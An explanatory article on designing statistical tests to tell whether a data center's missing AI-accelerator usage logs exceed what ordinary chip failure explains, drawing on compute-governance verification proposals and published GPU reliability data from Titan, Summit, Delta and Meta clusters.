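# Statistical tests for excess missing usage logs on AI accelerators

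## What missing usage logs are and why an inspector counts them

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Companies train their largest models on thousands of them at once, for weeks or months at a time. Several proposals for governing AI start from that fact. If a government or a treaty body wanted to forbid certain training runs, it could check the chips that such runs need. Each chip would keep a usage log, a protected record of what the chip computed, either on the chip itself or on a server that the checking side trusts. The party that runs the data center and has to show its compliance is the operator, and the party that reads the logs is the inspector. (Much of the literature calls them the prover and the verifier.)

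A missing log is a usage log that should exist for a chip in the period under audit but that nobody can read. Chips break, and a broken chip's log may be unreadable, so every sizable operator, however honest, will have some missing logs. An operator with something to hide has a reason to wreck chips and create more, because an inspector can learn nothing from a wrecked chip. The statistical problem is to decide when a data center has more missing logs than ordinary breakage would explain.

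### What the log records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives a detailed early design for such a log. It covers both governments checking domestic companies and rival states checking each other.

The design relies on the fact that every chip in a large training run always holds an up-to-date piece of the model. A large neural network does not fit into one accelerator's memory, so the operator splits its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into shards and puts one on each chip. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, take snapshots of the shard at random times. At each clock cycle, there would be a small chance that the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the shard to storage that the operator controls. The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy, a short string that works as a fingerprint. Anyone with the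 same data can recompute the hash, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same one.

Only the hash goes into the log. The firmware can write it to on-chip memory that no other software can alter, or the chip can sign the hash, send it to the trusted server and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. The snapshots have to happen at random times, because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

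When inspectors later examine a chip, they confirm its serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the operator must then provide a training transcript, meaning the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints that produced the hashed weights. Inspector and operator rerun selected stretches of the training on a small cluster that both trust and check whether the results agree. Verifying transcripts is still an open research problem, as Shavit acknowledges, because the known methods are heuristic and researchers have broken some of them. But if it can be made to work, even a single hash would be strong evidence of which training run took place. A shard contains millions of values that are almost fully determined by one particular run, so an operator would struggle to invent a second, innocent run that produces the same values.

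### Why one surviving log can expose a run

Because one log is enough to detect a forbidden run, the inspector can check a sample of chips. Shavit treats each inspection as an independent chance to find a chip that took part in the run and logged a snapshot of it. That chance is the run's share of the operator's chips multiplied by the probability that a chip in the run logged at least one snapshot. The inspector misses the run only if no inspection finds such a chip, and the sampling formula gives the number of inspections needed to make a miss as unlikely as the inspector wants.

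Shavit's table includes a projected model with 280 billion parameters that, trained on the recipe of DeepMind's Chinchilla, would take about 10²⁵ operations. That is a year's work for 314 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators running at full speed. If the operator owns 100,000 chips and each logs a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run hold at least one snapshot after thirty days. The other 5% have logs that are readable but empty, not missing. Each inspection of a randomly chosen chip then has about a 0.3% chance of finding a snapshot from the run, so an inspector who wants a 90% chance of catching it needs 771 inspections a year, or roughly 63 a month. Using fewer chips for longer improves the operator's odds of escape by less than 5%, because the inspector then gets more rounds in which to draw each chip.

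By the same arithmetic, an operator would have to lose the logs of nearly all 314 chips to hide the run. Losing half of them lowers the inspector's chance of success from 90% to about 68%, and pushing it below 5% requires losing about 307. If the inspector reads every log instead of a sample, which would be easy wherever the hashes are stored on a trusted server, one surviving log from the 314 chips is enough to detect the run, provided it contains a snapshot. The logs lost to hide a run would add to those lost through ordinary breakage.

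Sampling works well for finding surviving logs but poorly for detecting missing ones. In the case above, 771 draws from 100,000 chips would include only two or three of the 307. The inspector therefore has to count missing logs across the whole site by checking its logs against a register of the operator's chips. Shavit's scheme already needs this register to make sure that no chips are left out of the sampling, and somebody has to update it whenever the operator resells or damages a chip.

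### Fault or malice

Shavit addresses the loophole in a footnote. If a large number of one operator's chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the inspecting side can open an investigation into whether the operator is lying. Shavit calls this scenario rare but does not say how many chips make a large number. Chips fail all the time, so smaller losses would be routine.

One option is to allow no missing records at all. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) analyses audits in which one side commits to a set of records and must later reveal a random selection. Its detection figures hold if the auditor counts a record that cannot be revealed as a failure. If each record has a 10% chance of selection, the audit hits at least one of fifty bad records more than 99% of the time, but a single bad record only 10% of the time. Cankaya's *A System Overview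 for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is just as strict about data that the operator has promised to keep. An operator who cannot produce the data behind a hash fails the challenge. This rule is reasonable for files, which an operator can back up, but much less so for hashes whose only copy is inside a burned-out chip, because every large data center would fail it.

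The inspector therefore has to tolerate some losses, and then faces what Cankaya calls the attribution problem. The inspector cannot tell from a technical mismatch alone whether it was caused by attempted evasion, a stray cosmic ray or a mistake in the checking software. Operators who know they can dismiss anomalies as malfunctions will be much less deterred by the threat of detection, but if inspectors treat every bug as a violation, false accusations will soon wreck the agreement. Under the draft, the two sides would test the system beforehand to learn what its innocent failures look like, and would agree on steps for disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice.

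The draft also proposes something close to a limit on losses. In the proposed audit facility, machines from both sides examine the operator's data, and anyone who deliberately triggers a fault can leak one bit of information to the inspector. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on an acceptable rate of such faults, above which they would become suspicious. Because the concern is a leak of the operator's secrets, suspicion falls mainly on the inspector's equipment. The same idea applies easily to missing logs, but the draft does not give a rate or explain how to derive one.

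*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) comes nearest to a test for missing records. It proposes a device that hashes all traffic into and out of a data center, and notes that the operator controls when connections break and when hardware appears to fail. A staged failure looks the same from outside as a real one, because in both cases the response never arrives in full. The paper therefore suggests screening the records for suspicious failure rates. It gives a typical rate of about one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, but doesn't specify a test or a threshold.

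The inspector also cannot rely on the operator's repair records to explain each loss. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that nobody fully diagnoses most of the chips that data centers replace, because replacing a chip costs less than investigating it. Even an honest operator therefore could not say what caused many of the losses.

No published protocol seems to test whether a count of missing logs is too high. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, from on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras to whistleblower protection and satellite surveillance, and lists no such test. The methods have to come from elsewhere, mainly from reliability statistics, which studies how and when equipment fails, and from other monitoring systems that have had to distinguish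 accidents from deliberate acts.

### How far the hardware has come

The gap may exist partly because there are no logs to count yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) reports that commercial accelerators, including the H100, have no sealed logging. They have activity counters, but whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the readings.

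In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) described a separate secure processor that would sit beside the accelerator and save snapshots of its memory. They thought one version could be ready for existing chips in under two years, but judged that the great majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research first. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (July 2025) still expected that a determined state could get around checks built into chips until researchers made substantial progress on the open engineering problems.

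Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives a more specific verdict. The paper, dated April 2026, grades twenty governance mechanisms by readiness and puts on-chip compute metering in the class "requires R&D", which means technically plausible but without working prototypes. Metering counts operations, whereas Shavit's log takes fingerprints of weights, but both depend on a record that the operator cannot alter. Ansari describes three designs:

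- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each counting down an allowance of computation. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but no single tamper-proof boundary would protect them.
- A guard processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator and watches everything that passes in and out. This is easier to harden, but if it fails, everything fails with it.
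- The performance counters that H100s already have, adapted for the purpose. This is the cheapest route and, in Ansari's assessment, the weakest against a hostile operator, because engineers designed the counters for debugging.

Ansari cites estimates that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

Some later work monitors the chip from outside. The device of Cankaya and colleagues hashes traffic, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks an operator's declarations against the electric current a GPU draws. Such records can survive the chip's failure, which would make missing logs rarer. For logs stored on the chip, nobody has field data on how often ordinary failure destroys them, so an inspector would have to estimate that from general accelerator failure rates.

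### The logic of the test, with twenty coins

A test of missing logs uses the same reasoning as any test of chance, which a coin example can show. Somebody tosses twenty coins out of sight and reports the number of heads. You suspect that they sometimes turn a few tails over first.

With honest tossing, the expected count is ten heads. Suppose the person reports fifteen. Honest tossing gives fifteen or more heads about 2.1% of the time. This figure is the p-value, the chance of a count at least as high as the one found if only luck is at work. The calculation assumes the person is honest and takes no account of how common cheats are, so the p-value is not the chance that the person is honest.

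We can turn this into a rule by choosing a threshold in advance and raising an alarm whenever the reported number reaches it. The false alarm rate is the chance that the rule flags an honest person. Power is the chance that it flags a dishonest one. Power is higher when the person cheats more, so turning over seven coins is easier to catch than turning over four.

| Alarm at | False alarm rate | Power if four tails are turned | Power if seven tails are turned |
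|---|---|---|---|
| 14 heads or more | 5.8% | 59% | 94% |
| 15 heads or more | 2.1% | 41% | 87% |
| 16 heads or more | 0.6% | 25% | 75% |

No row is best on every column. A stricter rule spares more honest people but misses more cheats, and with only twenty coins, a cheat who turns over four has a fair chance of going undetected under any of the three rules. Accepting more false alarms can always increase a test's power. One version of the check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* caught every case of a second workload sharing the chip, but its alarm was also on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, and the paper rightly calls such a monitor useless.

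An inspector can tolerate more false alarms when an alarm leads only to a mild response. Baker and colleagues list the possible responses to an ambiguous finding in rising order of severity. The mildest is a request for clarification, which costs little. The most severe is a demand that the operator switch off whole clusters during an investigation, which has a high economic cost.

In a data center, each chip is like a coin, and a missing log is like heads. Consider a hypothetical site with 20,000 accelerators in 2,500 servers of eight. The benign rate, the share of chips expected to lose their logs through ordinary failure, is 0.2% over a 90-day audit, so the expected count is 40. The inspector finds 64, which is 24 more than expected. Even an honest site will not lose exactly 40 logs in every audit, so the p-value depends on how widely counts at honest sites vary around 40. For coins, we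 can calculate this variation because each coin has an even chance of heads and no coin affects another. For accelerators, someone has to estimate the benign rate from experience, and failures can be linked, since one bad power supply can disable all eight chips in a server.

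## Deciding which chips count as having a missing log

Comparing 64 missing logs with an expected 40 only makes sense if both numbers count the same thing. But it isn't always clear whether a chip should count. It may stop responding and come back after a reboot, go to the manufacturer for repair, or work perfectly with nothing in its log. At the hypothetical site, decisions about 24 such chips would create or erase the whole excess, so the inspector needs written rules before anyone opens a log.

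### Five things an inspector can find

| What the inspector finds | Does it enter the test? | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead chip, unreadable log | Yes | Adds one to the count of missing logs |
| Dead chip, readable log | No | The inspector checks the log as usual and records the death |
| Working chip, blank log | No | The inspector compares the number of blanks with the number due to chance |
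| Log with a gap | Only if the chip is dead and the gap is long | The inspector records when the gap starts and ends |
| Absent chip | No | The operator has to account for each one |

The main count should include only dead chips with unreadable logs, because the expected count of 40 refers only to those chips. Suppose half of all chip failures make the log unreadable, so the hypothetical site expects 80 dead chips and 40 missing logs. An inspector who compared the 64 missing logs with the 80 expected deaths would think the site had unusually few failures. Including every dead chip in both the observed and expected counts would be consistent, but it would make the excess harder to detect, because 24 extra deaths are a 60% excess over 40 but only a 30% excess over 80.

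Absent chips also need their own rule, because counting them with burned-out chips could hide a diversion. Ordinary failure leaves a broken chip behind, so the expected number of absent chips at a well-run site is close to zero. In a combined count, an operator could move ten chips to a secret facility and the total would still look unremarkable.

"Dead" also needs a definition, because some failures are temporary. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of Nvidia's A100 and H100 accelerators, describes errors that disable a GPU until somebody resets it or reboots its server. In one such error, called falling off the bus, the server loses its connection to the GPU. The disconnected chip looks dead and its log looks lost, but both may be recoverable. *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer* (Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) describes a wave of these disconnections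 on Titan, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 18,688 GPUs. A fault in how the cards connected to the rest of the system caused the disconnections, and soldering the cards almost eliminated them.

A workable rule is to call a chip dead if it still does not respond after a reset, a reboot and a move to a server known to work. Its log would count as unreadable only if the inspector, not just the operator, has tried to read it directly and failed.

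### Blank logs on working chips

A working chip can have an empty log by chance, as about 5% of chips do after 30 days in Shavit's example. The number of snapshots in that example follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate. With an average of *f* snapshots a day, the chance of none in *t* days is e^(−*ft*).

At Shavit's rate of 0.1 a day, the chance that a chip's log is blank over 30 days is e⁻³, so about 1,000 of the hypothetical site's 20,000 chips would have blank logs. About 50 would have blank logs over 60 days, and two or three over 90 days, when the chance is e⁻⁹.

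An inspector who counted blanks as missing logs in a 30-day audit would add about 1,000 innocent cases to the count. That number would typically vary by about 31 in either direction from one audit to the next, so an excess of 24 destroyed logs would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

The figure for 90 days holds only if the chips run all the time, because a chip that is switched off takes no snapshots. If every chip were off for half the audit period, the chance of a blank log would rise to e⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1.1%, and the site would have about 220 blank logs instead of two or three.

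One remedy is to lengthen the audit period. At Shavit's snapshot rate, chips must run continuously for about 99 days before the expected number of blank logs at the site falls below one. Another remedy is to take snapshots more often. A 30-day audit would need about one every three days to reach the same level, but Shavit wants to keep the rate as low as possible because when one chip in a training run pauses, the others may have to wait.

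A heartbeat entry would use fewer resources. The firmware would write a short signed line at a regular interval, such as every hour, with the time and a running number. The line would contain no fingerprint of the weights, so unlike a snapshot it could keep to a fixed schedule. A chip that never switched off would write 2,160 hourly heartbeats over 90 days. A blank log on such a chip would then mean that the logging had failed or somebody had interfered with it, not that the log was blank by chance, and the chip would still be there to examine. If the chip also sent its heartbeats to the trusted server, the last one would show when a dead chip failed, to within an hour.

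### Gaps, and records that failures destroy

Heartbeats would also reveal gaps, some of which have innocent causes. Titan provides the clearest documented case. Its staff had two records of double-bit errors (memory faults that the hardware can detect but not correct), a central console log and a counter stored on each GPU card. The counters showed fewer errors than the console log. Tiwari and colleagues suspected that an error sometimes shut down the node (the server with its GPU) before the card had recorded it, and the vendor confirmed this. They did not quantify the shortfall. Nie, Tiwari and colleagues chose not to use the counters for double-bit errors in a later study of Titan, *A Large-Scale Study of Soft-Errors on GPUs in the Field* (2016).

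These cards lost only the log entries closest to the failure. This suggests that audits should treat a short gap next to a known crash as ordinary, but require an explanation for a three-day gap on a chip that worked before and after it.

The figures other computing centers have published for missing records do not measure the log-loss fraction, which is the share of failed chips whose logs nobody can read afterwards. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, studied Summit, another Oak Ridge machine, with nearly 28,000 GPUs. Its power and temperature data lacked 30% of the expected observations, but they do not attribute this to broken GPUs. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, had complete data for only 15 of 69 GPU incidents at a computing center in Göttingen. The other 54 lacked usable archives,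 for reasons that may have been unrelated to the hardware.

The Göttingen study is more informative about the moment of failure. In all five disconnections that the team could analyse, some or all of the GPU's measurements stopped at or immediately after the failure. The earlier measurements survived because a separate monitoring system had already collected them.

The share of usage logs that ordinary failure would destroy depends heavily on where the log is stored and when the chip writes it. *GPUAlert* (2026), a monitor for training jobs, requires the log to exist before the job can crash. Shavit's server-based version has a similar safeguard, since a chip cannot resume work until the server has acknowledged the hash. A chip that died under that system would lose at most the snapshot in progress. If the log were stored only on the chip, a single burned-out component could destroy the records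 for the whole audit period.

Operators could also exploit gaps. If only completely unreadable logs counted as missing, an operator could wreck a chip, leave one harmless day of its log readable and report the rest as a gap. The rules should therefore set in advance how much of a log can be unreadable before it counts as missing. For example, a dead chip's log might count as missing if more than a tenth of its heartbeats are unreadable. If a working chip's log has a long gap, the inspector can examine the chip itself.

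### Which chips, and for how long

The count also needs a population, and the natural choice is every chip on the operator's register on the first day of the audit, plus any that arrive later. A suitable source for this list is the central registry proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which would track each chip from the factory through every change of owner.

The size of the population depends on the definition, even for a single machine. Titan had 18,688 GPUs, but *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) counts about 19,200 positions where a GPU could sit. Operators also replace hardware, so *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) draws on records of more than 30,000 GPUs that served in Titan between 2012 and 2019. It analyses only the 19,319 in the older batch, on the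 grounds that pooling them with the newer ones would be misleading.

A study of when to replace hardware can list positions, but the register for an audit of logs should list chips, because one position loses two logs if its chip dies and the replacement dies too. The register should identify each chip by the number built into the silicon, since labels are too easy to move. Fortune (2026) reported the US Justice Department's allegation that people diverting Nvidia chips to China used a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off servers and put them on dummy servers, which later fooled a Commerce Department audit.

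Chips also move for legitimate reasons. Summit's staff occasionally shifted GPUs between nodes, so an error log that gave only the location did not identify the GPU. Oles and colleagues traced the GPUs through boot logs, which record the serial numbers present each time a node restarts. An inspector could do the same, as long as a moved chip keeps its entry on the register.

The population should also include spares and returned chips. On Titan, GPUs with double-bit errors went to a separate cluster for stress tests, and some then went back to the vendor. Tiwari and colleagues note that the failures in those tests would probably otherwise have happened in production. An audit that covered only production chips would miss such failures, and an operator could hide the destruction of a chip by first moving it to the spare pool. A chip should stay in the population wherever it goes, and the operator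 should not ship it out until the inspector has tried to read its log.

Because chips are added and removed over time, the inspector should measure exposure in chip-days. Each chip contributes one chip-day for every day it is on the register and not yet dead. Ignoring the few that die, the hypothetical site has 20,000 × 90 = 1.8 million chip-days, so 40 missing logs is a rate of one per 45,000 chip-days. If another 10,000 chips arrive on day 60, they add 300,000 chip-days and about seven expected missing logs. An inspector who treated the new chips as present throughout would expect 20 missing logs from them, so the operator could destroy about 13 logs without raising the total above what the inspector expected.

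Days on the register are a better measure than hours of use because the operator controls the usage records. Whichever measure the inspector chooses, the benign rate from the reference site has to be based on the same one.

The inspector can also use chip-days to handle the cases that the test leaves out. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of its chips' activity and shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Absent chips, gaps, unexplained blanks and the missing logs themselves all add to the unverified total. However, 64 missing logs cover at most 5,760 chip-days, whereas Shavit's example of a 280-billion-parameter model needs about 115,000.

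The last choice is the unit to count. Each chip should count once, however many errors it has. Summit's 295 double-bit errors fell on 112 GPUs, and a single GPU had about a tenth of them. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the Titan data, uses only each GPU's first failure. For missing logs, the inspector should record each chip and also note its server and rack. Sixty-four missing logs could come from 64 servers or from eight servers that lost all their logs, and any later correction for shared failures depends on which happened.

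### Why the rules have to come first

All these choices are debatable, and someone who has already seen the count can argue for the ones that favor their side. Suppose the inspector at the hypothetical site announces 64 missing logs. The operator replies that ten of the chips were absent because they were on their way to the manufacturer, nine responded after a repair, and five had a few readable entries. Excluding these chips lowers the count to 40. An inspector could likewise raise an unremarkable count of 44 to 64 by adding three blank logs, twelve logs with gaps and five absent chips.

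Honest analysts can get different results from the same data by choosing different, reasonable ways to count. Tiwari and colleagues examined where in Titan's cabinets single-bit errors (small memory faults that the hardware corrects) were most common. With every GPU included, the top level had the most errors. Excluding the ten worst GPUs reversed the trend, and excluding the worst fifty left the errors spread fairly evenly. The number of affected GPUs was about the same at every level however many they excluded.

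Hand-written labels are especially easy to reinterpret. The Göttingen incident catalogue lists 24 cases as "GPU fell off bus" and another 31 as "GPU error / problem", while Bidollahkhani and colleagues selected seven disconnections for study. Standard error codes can be ambiguous too. *Story of Two GPUs* openly excludes Nvidia's error 13, which is sensible because user software usually causes it. But Titan's staff found a node that kept producing error 13 whatever program it ran, because of a hardware problem. Audit rules should therefore depend on things that both sides can check, such as whether the log opens, and not on the supposed cause, which is in dispute.

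The two sides would register the rules in advance by writing them down, signing them and exchanging a hash of the document before the inspector opens any logs. Whoever classifies the chips should not know the running total. The document also needs a default for cases nobody foresaw. For example, when an incident's date was uncertain, the Göttingen team looked for a matching fault on the recorded day or in the three days before it, and discarded the incident if they found none. That default works for research, but in an audit it would reward an operator for reporting failures late. It would be safer to count an undated loss as inside the audit period unless the operator can show otherwise, and to apply the same default at the reference site.

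Registering the rules stops both sides from changing them to suit the chips they find, but the operator also learns which kinds of loss the test ignores. If nobody followed up absent chips, an operator with something to hide would ship chips away instead of burning them out. Every category outside the main count therefore needs its own check and expected number in the same document.

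## Estimating how many logs benign failure should destroy

The expected count is the product of three numbers:

*expected count = chips × chance of hardware failure in the audit period × log-loss fraction*

Suppose that 2% of the hypothetical site's 20,000 chips have a hardware failure in 90 days, and that 10% of those failures leave an unreadable log. The benign rate is then 2% × 10% = 0.2%, and the expected number of unreadable logs is 20,000 × 0.2% = 40.

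"Failure" here means any hardware fault that stops a chip from working, even if a reset brings the chip back. The site has 400 such failures in an audit. If 320 of them clear after a reset or reboot, the remaining 80 are the dead chips from the previous section.

An inspector could also start from the dead chips, half of which have unreadable logs, and calculate 20,000 × 0.4% × 50% = 40. Either method works, as long as the failure rate and the log-loss fraction use the same definition of failure. Combining the broad failure rate with the log-loss fraction for dead chips would give an expected count of 200, and combining the dead-chip rate with the broad fraction would give 8. These mistakes are easy to make because published failure rates rarely count only dead chips.

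Published rates also come in different units. A rate of 2% in 90 days is about 8% a year, or one failure per 4,500 chip-days. If the site adds or removes chips during the audit, the inspector can divide its total chip-days by 4,500 to estimate the number of failures. Rates per server also need to be converted to rates per chip, since a failed server may contain one broken chip, eight, or none.

### Failure rates in large training runs

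The most widely used figures come from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta blamed 148 of them on faulty GPUs and 72 on the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. (The printed share for faulty GPUs is 30.1%, but 148 is 35% of 419. The counts in the table do add up to 419, so they are the safer figures.)

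The run amounted to about 2,424 chip-years, so the annual failure rate depends on what we include:

- 6% for faulty GPUs alone
- 9% with GPU memory added
- 11% with every other fault that Meta put in its GPU category
- 17% for interruptions of any kind, including software bugs and network cables

The hypothetical site's 8% a year lies between the first two figures. The last figure equals one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which Cankaya and colleagues give as typical in their paper on hashing a data center's traffic. It is a reasonable estimate of how often something stops a training run, but an inspector who used it as a rate of chip failure would attribute too many missing logs to benign failure.

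Meta's newer paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 10% per GPU per year, down from 17%. The paper's table lists 678 interruptions, including 155 attributed to GPU memory and 50 to faulty GPU computation. At that rate, 678 interruptions would take about 74 days to accumulate.

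On the same assumption, memory and computation faults together caused interruptions at a rate of about 3% a year, a third of the Llama 3 figure. Nearly all of the improvement was in the rate for computation faults, which fell from 6% to under 1%. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific kinds of failure and the aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs. Memory is now the leading cause of interruptions, but only because computation faults fell so far. The rate for memory faults also fell slightly, from about 3% a year to 2.4%.

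The fall in the computation figure may not mean that fewer chips break. Isolating a suspect GPU early prevents it from interrupting the job again but does not repair it. The GPU is still on the register an inspector checks, and its log may still be unreadable.

Data on Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100, are scarcer. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 B200s, in 63 servers of eight, that trained the language model Solar Open. Over 55 days of measurements, the team identified 21 failures of individual servers, of which 13 were GPU hardware failures, four were slowdowns and four had unknown causes. Thirteen failures in 76 chip-years is about 17% a year, roughly twice the Llama 3 figure for GPUs and their memory. But the sample is small, and the cluster had only recently entered service.

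IBM instead measured the share of servers that crashed each month on Vela, its AI training system. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports an average of about 2% over two years and a worst case of 5%. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates this as hardware failures on 2–5% of nodes a month, which makes the worst case look like the upper end of the normal range.

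At the hypothetical site, IBM's average would mean about 150 server crashes in 90 days. It's hard to convert that into a number of chips. The main cause of crashes on Vela was failure of the board that holds the GPUs, and in most cases the vendor had to repair or replace the system. If a full board were sent away after every crash, 1,200 chips would leave the site, most of them probably still working. But some crashes came from problems with the server's ordinary memory and involved no GPU fault.

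### Most failures don't kill the chip

All of these figures overstate the number of lost logs, because a chip can stop a job and be working again an hour later. The clearest evidence comes from Delta, a machine at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* reports both its errors and its replacements:

| Delta's GPUs | Period | Critical errors | GPUs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 A100s | 895 days | 14,821 | 4 |
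| 608 H100s | 146 days | 1,821 | 2 |

That is one replacement for every 3,700 errors on the A100s and one for every 910 on the H100s. (A preprint of the same study, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues' *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), has identical counts in its third version. Its first version covers a different fleet and reaches different findings, so it matters which one an inspector cites.)

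Many of the errors did not indicate a broken chip. On the H100s, 1,737 of the 1,821 errors were faults in the unit that manages memory addresses, and a bug in a user's program can cause such faults. Others were hardware faults that a reset or a reboot cleared.

The replacement rates are about 0.4% a year for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s. At those rates, the hypothetical site would lose 18 or 41 chips in 90 days, compared with the 80 dead chips in the example. These estimates are very uncertain. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements, so its 95% interval (the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well) corresponds to losing from about 5 to nearly 150 chips. Delta's figures also exclude its testing phase, when staff replaced faulty hardware before regular use began.

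Other sites show the same pattern. On Vela, the most common problem was a slowdown in the link between a GPU and its server, and a reset fixed it at least 95% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to just seven servers. In Lablup's data, error codes identified ten GPU failures on only seven servers, one of which failed three times. The prescribed remedy for each of those codes was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server.

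Lablup also describes one GPU that the operators did replace. Over 55 days, the GPU swapped 254 faulty memory rows for spare ones. It never produced an error code, and then the server stopped detecting it. An inspector who estimated losses from error codes would have counted ten failures that probably left every log intact and missed the one most likely to have destroyed a log.

Automatic recovery is weaker evidence that chips survive, because software can resolve a failure by moving the job to a spare server and leaving a dead chip behind. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times during the 54 days of the Llama 3 run. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a platform of about 2,000 newly installed accelerators, reports that the share of hardware failures resolved without human help rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July. The time needed to repair a server there still depended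 mainly on the schedule of the outside firm that serviced the accelerators.

A severity scale would be more useful to an inspector than a total fault count. Li and colleagues describe a six-level scale for Huawei's accelerators. Faults at the lowest level need no action, and faults at the highest level cause the system to isolate the chip completely. The number of highest-level faults should be much closer to the number of dead chips than the total is.

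### How much sites differ

An inspector has good reason to doubt that two sites with the same chips will fail at about the same rate. The evidence comes from *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024), which covers two Meta clusters over 11 months. RSC-1 has about 16,000 A100s and RSC-2 about 8,000. Both clusters have the same design and operator, with eight GPUs per server.

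The team counted a failure when a job on more than 128 GPUs ended because a server stopped responding, or when a job failed around the time a server failed a critical health check. On this measure, RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and RSC-2 had 2.34, a ratio of 2.8.

Some of these failures didn't involve GPUs, since the health checks also cover networks and file systems. But definitions don't seem to explain the whole difference, because staff also swapped GPUs about three times as often on RSC-1. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that its workloads may put more strain on the chips. They don't give the number of swaps, which would have been the paper's most useful figure for an inspector.

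RSC-1's 30-day average also varied over time, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year. A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links caused a spike in the summer of 2024. The recorded rate tended to rise when staff added a new health check, because the check revealed problems that had probably existed all along.

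Other operators report swings of a similar size. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that the daily hardware failure rate on a cluster of thousands of GPUs fell from 2% to 0.1% as engineers dealt with recurring faults. It is unclear what the percentages are measured against, but the rate changed twentyfold at one site. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the rate on their 32,000-GPU job.

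Failures are also uneven within a site. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, found that the timing of major GPU failures on a large production cluster was close to random, but that past failures were a good guide to which servers would fail. The 5% of servers their system ranked as riskiest had 64% of the later failures, so a server in that group failed about 34 times as often as one outside it.

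The formula still works if the reference site has a similar mix of good and bad servers, because the average rate then gives the right total. But a site that received a bad batch could have several times the average number of failures without any wrongdoing. Repeated failures on the same servers also make the number of failures larger than the number of chips affected, and each chip can lose its log only once.

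The next table scales the main field results to the hypothetical site. We assume eight GPUs per server where a source gives rates per server.

| Fleet | Period | What counts as a failure | Number for 20,000 chips over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC-1, about 16,000 A100s | 11 months | Failure of a large job, traced to infrastructure | 1,460 |
| RSC-2, about 8,000 A100s | 11 months | Failure of a large job, traced to infrastructure | 530 |
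| Llama 3 run, 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Any unexpected interruption | 850 |
| Llama 3 run, 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Interruption blamed on a GPU or its memory | 450 |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | About 74 days | Interruption blamed on GPU computation or memory | 160 |
| Solar Open cluster, 504 B200s | 55 days | GPU hardware failure | 840 |
| Delta, 608 H100s | 146 days | GPU replaced | 41 |
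| Delta, 448 A100s | 895 days | GPU replaced | 18 |

The highest number is about 80 times the lowest. Most of that spread comes from the definition of failure, which the inspector can control. The rest comes from differences between chips, workloads and operators, and the inspector has to measure those.

### The log-loss fraction

No published study seems to give the log-loss fraction for AI accelerators. Because the chips don't yet keep usage logs, operators have had no reason to check whether an inspector could still read a log from a broken GPU. The 10% in the running example is therefore invented.

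The nearest published figure comes from Delta, where a server occasionally locked up before its driver could record the error. Staff recorded 27 such lockups on the A100 servers and nine on the H100 servers, equal to 0.18% and 0.49% of all GPU errors. It would be a mistake to use these percentages as the log-loss fraction, because they compare lockups with errors, very few of which led staff to replace a GPU. Each lockup also lost only one line in a server's log, while a usage log might hold months of a chip's records.

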